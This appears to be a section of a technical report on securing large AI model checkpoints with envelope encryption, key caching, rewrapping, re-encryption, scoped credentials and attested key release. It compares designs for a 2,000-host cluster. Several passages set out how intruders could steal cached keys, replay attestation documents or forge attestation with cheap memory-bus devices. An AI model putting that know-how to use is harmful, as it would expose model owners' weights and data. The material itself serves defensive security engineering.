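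Rotation is more useful if old key versions are eventually deleted. Kanagala and colleagues described in 2018 how Google's internal key service did this. Each team chose how often to rotate its keys and how long its ciphertext had to stay readable, for instance 30 days or two years, and the service calculated how many old versions to keep and deleted the rest. A similar scheme could suit training checkpoints that nobody needs after a month, since deleting an old version of the root key would make every remaining data key copy wrapped under it useless. Deletion wouldn't stop someone who had already unwrapped a data key, and a mistaken deletion would destroy a checkpoint the team still wanted. Kanagala and colleagues call rotation error-prone, with data loss as the result.

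### Rewrapping the data keys

Rewrapping also takes little compute, because it processes only the small wrapped keys. The AWS KMS `ReEncrypt` call rewraps a data key without revealing it to the caller. Rewrapping a checkpoint's 1,000 keys should take about a second, even in a CloudHSM key store.

On January 29, 2026, S3 added `UpdateObjectEncryption`, an operation that re-encrypts a file's data key under a new root key, according to AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026). It typically finishes in milliseconds, whatever the file's size. AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data* states that older versions of a file and replicas in other buckets need separate requests, and that the operation fails on files under a retention lock.

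Before `UpdateObjectEncryption`, the owner had to rewrite a file to change its root key, and AWS still says so in some of its guidance. Copying a file over itself is slower, but it has the advantage that S3 encrypts the file under a new data key, whereas `UpdateObjectEncryption` leaves the data key unchanged.

Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues, in *Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption* (2017), analyzed why an unchanged data key is a problem. In their example, an attacker briefly controls both the key server and the storage service, and could steal the files but copies only the data keys. The owner then removes the attacker's access, replaces the root key and rewraps the data keys. If the attacker later gets the ciphertext, the stolen data keys still decrypt it.

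Everspaugh and colleagues argue that stealing the keys still helps this attacker, who already had access to all the data, because there is much less to copy. For the example checkpoint, the attacker has to copy only 32 KB of keys instead of 800 GB of weights.

Rewrapping is a poor response even to the theft of an intermediate key. The owner could create a new intermediate key, rewrap the 1,000 data keys under it and delete the old wrapped copies, so that the stolen key would unwrap nothing in storage. But the thief may have saved the old wrapped copies, which total less than a megabyte, and can unwrap the data keys from those at any time. Rewrapping is still a reasonable way to move to a new root key or to reorganize permissions.

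### Re-encrypting the files

Re-encryption makes the old data keys useless for the files in storage. The owner has to download each file, decrypt it, encrypt it under a new key, upload the result and delete the original.

The encryption itself is fast. In *Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes* (2020), Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues measured a peak AES speed of 4.45 GB per second on one core of an AMD 1920X, a desktop processor that is now quite old. At that speed, one pass over an 800 GB checkpoint takes three minutes, and decrypting plus encrypting takes six. Real software is slower. The CryptoTensors library took about a second to load each 800 MB, and at that rate the whole checkpoint would take some 17 minutes.

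On a single machine, transfer takes longer. At 10 gigabits per second, 800 GB takes about 11 minutes in each direction. Sixteen machines that split the files and upload while they download could finish in under a minute.

The operator should cut off the suspect hosts first, then re-encrypt on clean machines. The machines that re-encrypt handle the plaintext and the new keys, so using a compromised host would give the intruder the replacements. An intruder can also request the new keys from any suspect host that still has permission to unwrap them, so the operator has to wait out the KMS's own delay, D, before starting to re-encrypt.

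Re-encryption takes much longer when one intermediate key covers a whole training run. After 30 days of saves every 33 minutes, such a key opens about 1,300 checkpoints, or a little over a petabyte. The same 16 machines would need about 15 hours to re-encrypt them all. Deleting unneeded checkpoints would be much quicker.

*The Design and Implementation of a Rekeying-aware Encrypted Deduplication Storage System* (2016) distinguishes active revocation, which re-encrypts files immediately, from lazy revocation, which waits until each file is next updated. Lazy revocation saves work on files that change often. A finished checkpoint never changes, so under lazy revocation its old data keys would work forever. A running job writes new checkpoints under new keys, but the previous day's weights are still worth nearly as much to a thief as the current ones.

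*A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) takes a more optimistic view. Its design, meant for small companies, never re-encrypts stored data, on the grounds that each file has its own data key and a leaked key exposes one file. This is reasonable for office documents, but a leaked intermediate key exposes every file under it. The paper treats a leak of the key that unwraps all the others as the serious case, and relies on that key staying inside the company's trusted key service. An intermediate key cached on 2,000 hosts loses that protection.

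Re-encryption can't protect ciphertext that the thief has already copied. It also fails if an old copy survives somewhere the thief can reach. In a bucket that keeps old versions, uploading the new file leaves the previous one in place, still encrypted under the old key, and replicas and backups may also keep it. Boneh and colleagues point out that the owner must trust the storage provider to discard the old ciphertext.

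Re-encrypting quickly therefore limits the loss, and a cap on outgoing bandwidth gives the owner more time to do it. If a thief has all the keys but can copy files at only 10 MB per second, an owner who re-encrypts the checkpoint within an hour of the theft loses at most 36 GB of ciphertext, or 4.5% of an 800 GB checkpoint.

### Re-encrypting inside the storage service

Updatable encryption would avoid the download. The owner sends the storage service a short token, which the service uses to convert the ciphertext from the old key to a new one without learning the plaintext. Everspaugh and colleagues built a scheme that fully replaces the data key, but it ran at about 116 KB per second, so the example checkpoint would take 80 days.

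Boneh and colleagues made this far more practical with two schemes. The first re-encrypted about 80 MB per second on one core, or 800 GB in 2.8 hours, but its ciphertext is 36% larger than the data. The second wraps the old ciphertext in another layer of ordinary encryption. It reached 3.8 GB per second, or 800 GB in three and a half minutes. With this scheme, the owner must fix the maximum number of re-encryptions in advance, and every reader has to remove each added layer. Neither limit is serious for a checkpoint, which an owner might re-encrypt once or twice. At the AES speed they measured, an extra layer would add about 0.2 seconds to reading an 800 MB file.

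The storage service would have to support the scheme, however. S3's `UpdateObjectEncryption` only rewraps the data key.

### What investigators can still reconstruct

Suppose an operator discovers that an intruder controlled one host in the cluster for an hour that included a checkpoint load. The operator needs to know which files the intruder could have decrypted.

Without a cache, the KMS log shows which files a compromised host could decrypt, because it lists every request from that host. With a cached intermediate key, the log has only one entry for that host, so the operator must treat all 1,000 files under that key as exposed.

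The storage service's log can narrow this down. S3 can record the caller and file name for each download if the operator has turned on access logs or CloudTrail data events. If the log shows that the compromised host downloaded only its own files, and that no unfamiliar caller downloaded the rest, the thief probably has keys to about 940 files but not the files themselves, so re-encrypting those files quickly would still protect them. The KMS log alone can't show whether re-encryption is worth the effort, with or without a cache.

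When S3 does the decryption, its download log supplies nearly all the information that a bucket-level key removes from the KMS log, because the host can't get plaintext without a download. Under client-side encryption, a host may download a file on Monday and decrypt it on Friday with a cached key, and neither S3 nor KMS records the decryption.

Only the host can record the use of a cached key. The caching program could write an entry for every lookup, with the time, the file, the key and whether the key was in the cache. At half a kilobyte per entry, the 125,000 file reads of one load would produce about 60 MB of logs. The program should send each entry immediately to a separate machine, because an intruder with administrator rights can alter anything stored on the host.

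Such a log records only what the caching program did, so it has no entry when an intruder copies the key from memory and decrypts files with a different tool. An intruder can also stop the program from sending entries or make it send false ones. Entries from before the break-in remain reliable, though, and the operator can use them to see which keys were cached when the intruder arrived.

Comparing the two logs can also expose some intruders. Every cache miss in the host's log should match a request in the KMS log. If the KMS log contains an unwrap request from a host whose caching program recorded no matching miss, some other program on that host made the request.

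## Designs that limit requests and key holders together

An operator can reduce key requests without leaving keys on 2,000 hosts. Some designs change how long a host keeps a key or what the key decrypts, and others change which program or machine receives it. Most of these designs can be combined.

### Erasing keys when the load ends

A loader that reads each file once needs a data key only until it has decrypted that file, and an intermediate key only until it has decrypted the last file. With a five-minute cache, the keys for the last files stay usable for nearly five minutes after the load. If the loader clears its cache when it finishes, a later intruder finds no keys there, and the cluster makes no extra requests.

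The drawback is that every restart depends on the KMS. Fireworks AI warns customers that running jobs will fail if their KMS is unreachable for longer than the cache lasts. A synchronous training job is less vulnerable during a run because it needs keys only to load and save checkpoints. At Meta's interruption rate, a two-hour outage has about a one-in-three chance of coinciding with a restart. A longer cache would rarely help because the latest checkpoint normally has new keys.

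Reliably erasing a key from memory is difficult. In C, an optimizing compiler may remove the overwrite if the program never reads that memory again, so cryptographic libraries provide special functions for erasing keys. Languages that manage memory automatically can also leave extra copies of the key. Java's garbage collector, for example, can leave old copies behind when it moves objects. In Python, a loader can keep the key in a `bytearray` and overwrite it after use, but a library that accepts the `bytearray` may copy it into a `bytes` object, which cannot be overwritten. If the KMS's reply arrives as text, decoding it creates another copy.

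A more dependable method is to handle keys in a short-lived process and let it exit. Linux clears memory before giving it to another program, or as soon as it is released if `init_on_free` is set. This works in any language, although the operator still has to disable crash dumps and swapping.

### Keys and permissions for one job

An operator can also limit the data that a stolen key or credential exposes. Each checkpoint gets its own intermediate key, and each job gets a role that can unwrap only the keys for the checkpoint it is about to load. The access policy can enforce this restriction through the encryption context.

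The credentials should expire as well. Fireworks AI uses short-lived credentials to reach its customers' root keys and holds no permanent secret. On AWS, the customer's policy accepts a login token only if it carries both Fireworks' identity and the customer's own account number, so a token issued for another customer doesn't work.

AWS role sessions last at least 15 minutes. If the example cluster's scheduler issued 15-minute credentials at each of its 4.6 daily restarts, hosts could request keys for 69 minutes a day, and the authorized set would be empty for the other 95% of the day. Editing the key policy before and after each load would work less well, because AWS sometimes takes several minutes to apply a change and all 2,000 hosts would have to wait.

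The signed header of a CryptoTensors file contains two sets of access rules. According to Zhu and colleagues, the key service checks one and the loading program checks the other. The loader's rules restrain only honest users, since a thief with the master key can write a loader that ignores them. The key service's rules are stronger, but Zhu and colleagues assume that the service is trustworthy.

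With job-scoped permissions, the scheduler controls access, and anyone who can submit a job naming the checkpoint will receive valid credentials for it. Narrow roles also interfere with legitimate work, such as evaluating older checkpoints. An operator who widens the role after each failure will soon lose the benefit of restricting it.

### A separate key process on each host

Training programs include a lot of third-party code, and a flaw in any of it may let an attacker read the program's memory. An operator can keep keys out of that memory by running a small key process under a different user account. This process requests the keys, decrypts the files and puts the weights in memory that the training program can read.

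Eight loading processes on a host can also share one key process, which keeps the cluster at 2,000 requests instead of 16,000. Even if the training code is in Python, the key process can be written in a language that allows a program to reliably overwrite keys in memory. Using another language would also avoid the restriction on multithreaded Python in AWS's hierarchical keyring.

The local calls take only about two seconds per host, so speed depends mainly on copying. Passing 50 GB of weights between processes could take much longer if the software copied them several times, as the CryptoTensors library did. The key process should therefore decrypt the weights directly into the shared memory.

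The operator also has to keep the KMS credentials away from the training program. On many cloud machines, any program can obtain the machine's credentials from a local address, and a compromised training program could use them to call the KMS directly. It could also request decryption of files the job doesn't need, so the key process should accept requests only for files assigned to that host.

None of this stops an intruder with administrator rights, who can read the memory of both processes.

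### One copy decrypts and sends the weights to the rest

Only one copy of the model has to read the checkpoint from storage. Its 16 hosts can unwrap the data keys, decrypt the files and send the weights to the hosts in the same positions in the other 124 copies. The cluster then makes 1,000 key requests, one per file. That is half as many as with an intermediate key cached on every host, so this design needs no intermediate key. The other 1,984 hosts never receive a key for the stored files.

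Systems such as Orbax and FlashNext-RL already send weights between hosts, mainly to save time. In the Orbax test, this cut loading time by about 80%.

For the example cluster, the time depends heavily on how the hosts pass the weights along. Each reading host has 50 GB that 124 others need:

| Method | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reading host sends to each of the others in turn | 83 min | 8.3 min |
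| Every host that has the weights sends them to one more, in seven rounds | 4.7 min | 28 s |
| The hosts form a chain and forward 8 MB pieces as they arrive | 41 s | 4.1 s |

These are minimum times for the network alone. The chain is fastest on paper, but one slow host delays every host after it.

The network traffic needs its own encryption. Training clusters often use connections that bypass the main processor and send data unencrypted, so anyone able to tap the network could copy the weights. At the AES speed Boneh and colleagues measured, about three processor cores could encrypt a 100-gigabit stream. A host that forwards the weights needs about six, because it decrypts the incoming stream and encrypts the outgoing one. The temporary keys for these connections decrypt only the traffic sent over them, not the stored files.

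The 16 reading hosts take over part of the KMS's job because they decide which machines may receive weights. If they accept an intruder's machine as a 126th copy, it receives the whole model and nothing unusual appears in the KMS log. They could also send altered weights to every copy, so the receivers should check the weights against a signed list of hashes.

For a training job with many identical copies, this is probably the best design that needs no special hardware. It helps much less in a cluster that runs a single large copy, where every host has to read its own part.

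### Leaving decryption to the storage service

Server-side encryption keeps keys off all 2,000 hosts, and a bucket-level key keeps the number of KMS requests low, but the owner must trust the provider with both the data keys and the plaintext. Stolen credentials also become more useful, because a thief with a host's permissions can download decrypted files directly. The operator should restrict downloads to the cluster's private network and, where 16 hosts share a copy, give each position access only to its own files. This requires 16 roles, which S3 would count as separate requesters for its bucket-level keys, but they should add very few KMS calls.

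An owner who doesn't want the provider to decrypt the files could run a decryption service on a separate group of machines. To deliver each file to every copy once, these machines would have to send 100 TB in 3 minutes 13 seconds, or about 520 GB per second, which would take at least 42 machines with 100-gigabit connections. If one copy received the files and passed them on to the others, a single machine could send the 800 GB in just over a minute.

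### Releasing keys only to attested hosts

In the designs so far, the KMS identifies a host by its credentials, which an intruder can steal. Attestation adds a signed statement of what software the host is running. It is part of confidential computing, in which hardware isolates a program's memory even from the machine's operating system and administrators. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave.

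AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that run beside an ordinary one on the same host. Trail of Bits describes how an enclave gets a data key from AWS KMS:

1. The developer builds the loading program into an enclave image and computes hashes of it, called measurements. One of these, PCR0, identifies the exact code.
2. An administrator adds PCR0 to the root key's policy, so that the KMS will unwrap data keys only for that image.
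3. The running enclave creates a key pair and obtains a signed attestation document containing its measurements, its public key and the time.
4. The enclave sends the document and the wrapped data key to the KMS through the host. It still needs ordinary AWS credentials.
5. The KMS verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the policy.
6. The KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it under the enclave's public key.
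7. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key.

In the earlier notation, with pk for the enclave's public key, the reply is

R = Enc(pk, Unwrap(KEK, W, context))

In its reply, AWS leaves the field that normally contains the plaintext key empty. The host relays the reply but can't read the key in it. This protects the key from someone with administrator rights on the host, which a separate key process can't do.

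Attestation controls which hosts receive a key but not how long they keep it, so a cached key delays revocation in an enclave as much as on any other host.

### Gaps in the exchange

The KMS accepts an attestation document for up to five minutes, and nothing ties the document to a particular request. As Trail of Bits explains, a malicious host can therefore copy the document and reuse it for other requests. The host can't read the replies, which only the enclave can decrypt, but it can collect them and later give the enclave the wrong one. The example cluster loads in less than five minutes, so one copied document could be valid for the whole load.

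A host that alters traffic could encrypt a data key of its own choosing under the enclave's public key and pass it off as the KMS's reply. If the host also supplied a file encrypted under that data key, the enclave could load false weights. Trail of Bits recommends opening the encrypted connection to the KMS inside the enclave and building the expected certificate and root key identifier into the image. Even then, an AWS insider remains a theoretical threat, because AWS probably ends that connection outside its HSMs.

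The key policy is another weak point. If an administrator creates a key without a policy, AWS adds a default that lets the account grant permission to decrypt through IAM policies. Trail of Bits gives an example in which one policy statement lets an enclave role use the key only if the enclave has the correct measurement, but another allows any role in the account with the right IAM permissions, so an intruder with such a role can decrypt without an enclave.

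Someone who can edit the policy can remove the attestation requirement. The owner can forbid all edits, but a software update changes PCR0, so the updated software then can't access the old key. The policy could instead approve any image signed by the developer, which makes updates easy but shifts the risk to the signing key. AWS support can also restore a default policy for a locked key, so the owner still has to trust AWS.

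Responding to a leak also becomes harder because the `ReEncrypt` call doesn't support attestation. Trail of Bits advises designing the system so that it never needs to rotate data keys with `ReEncrypt`.

### From enclaves to whole hosts

Nitro Enclaves are a poor fit for large models. An AWS example that runs a language model in an enclave uses a machine without a GPU. In September 2025, AWS extended attestation to entire virtual machines, including those with GPUs and AI chips, and let customers restrict KMS keys to machines that pass attestation (AWS, 2025).

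According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the customer builds a machine image, records its reference measurements and puts them in the key policy. The KMS encrypts its reply under a public key in the machine's attestation document. But the customer has to configure the image safely. If the approved image lets administrators log in, they can read the keys even on a machine that passes every check.

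Measuring the boot image also can't detect an intruder who gets in later through a flaw in the approved software, so a flaw shared by all 2,000 hosts is still a risk.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic use a similar key exchange in their 2025 design for confidential inference. They consider three places for the KMS:

| Location of the KMS | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cloud provider's own service | Convenient, and may support attestation already | An attacker with the owner's administrator account can edit the policy |
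| A machine the model owner controls | Removes the risk of an edit through the cloud account | The owner has to build the KMS securely, check attestations correctly and protect an outside connection |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, especially if the enclave has no permanent storage |

They read RAND's report as effectively requiring the third option for models that need security level SL4 or SL5. A KMS inside the enclave would have to keep its keys in encrypted memory and run continuously, or have another way to recover them after a restart.

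The enclave in this design runs a general program for loading models, with no secrets built in. The parties can inspect its source code, build it independently and check that they get identical files. This lets the model owner confirm that an approved measurement matches the code they reviewed.

The design covers inference on accelerators such as GPUs but excludes the connections between them. This is a large omission for the example cluster, because the 16 hosts in each copy exchange data continuously.

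### Confidential GPUs

NVIDIA has been closing part of that gap. Its Blackwell systems can protect up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. An attestation service checks the GPUs and the host processor before the host receives the model's keys. NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

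These protections originally relied on virtual machines. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal on October 21, 2026. This deployment option lets AI developers run models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers while keeping the infrastructure provider outside the trusted area.

Confidential computing now slows inference only slightly if the software is well configured. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs in 14 configurations, and throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, or 3.9% on average. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which only two of the 14 reached. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured losses of about 1–3% with a suitable configuration but 30–40% with standard inference software.

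Confidential mode may slow checkpoint loading more than it slows steady inference. NVIDIA notes that the mode reduces the transfer rate between host and GPU, and a load consists largely of such transfers. NVIDIA's benchmark covers steady inference, after the weights are loaded, so an operator should time a load before committing a cluster to this mode.

A model the size of the example checkpoint could fit inside one protected server, so inference would not require sending data between hosts. But that server would then hold the keys to the whole checkpoint.

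### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the isolation that these systems depend on. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a device that cost under $1,000 to observe traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. They could then forge proof that a machine was protected, and they passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no protection.

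*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 of parts, that makes a server's memory ignore selected writes. The device undermines Intel's and AMD's protections, and an attacker can use it to forge attestation on Intel machines. The attacker needs one brief visit to install it and can do the rest through software.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position and mentions two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that guarded data centers resist such attacks better, because someone has to install a device in the machine. This security protects reasonably well against outsiders, but less well against a technician or a tampered delivery. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's protection that lets a malicious host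 read protected memory or forge attestation.

Forged attestation is especially serious for key release because the attacker's machine could be anywhere. AWS KMS accepts only attestation documents from AWS's own Nitro systems, so a forged Intel report would not obtain a key from it, but could obtain one from a key service that accepts Intel's reports. Chuang and colleagues suggest approving only individual processors known to be in secure locations, which is practical for an operator with 2,000 known hosts. The KMS should also keep checking credentials and network location as well as attestation.

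SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that even when attestation is genuine, an attacker can divert a connection that uses it to identify a server to a compromised machine, because the proof covers the server's software but not its location. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven countermeasures, and none prevented this. Hosts that stream weights to other hosts would face the same problem if they relied on attestation to recognize the receivers.

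The Weight Custody Manifest, a new open standard from the company OPAQUE that ties model weights to approved hardware, is also at an early stage. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### The designs compared

The table applies the earlier formulas to the example cluster, with each file read once per copy and a load time of 3 minutes 13 seconds. It assumes that the KMS limits each of the 16 positions in a copy to its own keys and that any host can download the encrypted files. It also assumes that the attacker is present during the load and can copy keys before the host erases them. D is the time the KMS takes to apply a permission change.

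A separate key process and attestation make it harder to take a key from a host. These columns don't measure that, so the numbers for a given set of keys stay the same.

| Design | Key requests per load | Delay at 100,000 per second | Delay at 1,800 per second | Hosts holding keys after the load | Hosts needed to open the whole checkpoint | Worst revocation delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
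| Plain caching: file keys for 5 min | 125,000 | 1.25 s | 69 s | 2,000 | 16 | D + 5 min |
| Plain caching: one intermediate key for 5 min | 2,000 | 0.02 s | 1.1 s | 2,000 | 1 | D + 5 min |
| File keys, each erased after use | 125,000 | 1.25 s | 69 s | 0 | 16 | D + 3 s |
| One intermediate key, erased after the load | 2,000 | 0.02 s | 1.1 s | 0 | 1 | D + 3 min 13 s |
| 16 intermediate keys per checkpoint, one for each position, erased after the load | 2,000 | 0.02 s | 1.1 s | 0 | 16 | D + 3 min 13 s |
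| The same 16 keys in a separate key process | 2,000 | 0.02 s | 1.1 s | 0 | 16, with administrator rights on each | D + 3 min 13 s |
| The same 16 keys, released only to attested hosts | 2,000 | 0.02 s | 1.1 s | 0 | 16, with the isolation broken on each | D + 3 min 13 s |
| One copy decrypts with file keys and streams the weights | 1,000 | 0.01 s | 0.6 s | 0 | 16, all in the reading copy | D + 3 s |
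| S3 decrypts with a bucket-level key | From a few to 125,000 | Up to 1.25 s | Up to 69 s | 0, but S3 may hold one | 1 by downloading plaintext, or 16 if S3 restricts each position | Not published for the KMS key; S3 checks its own permissions at each download |
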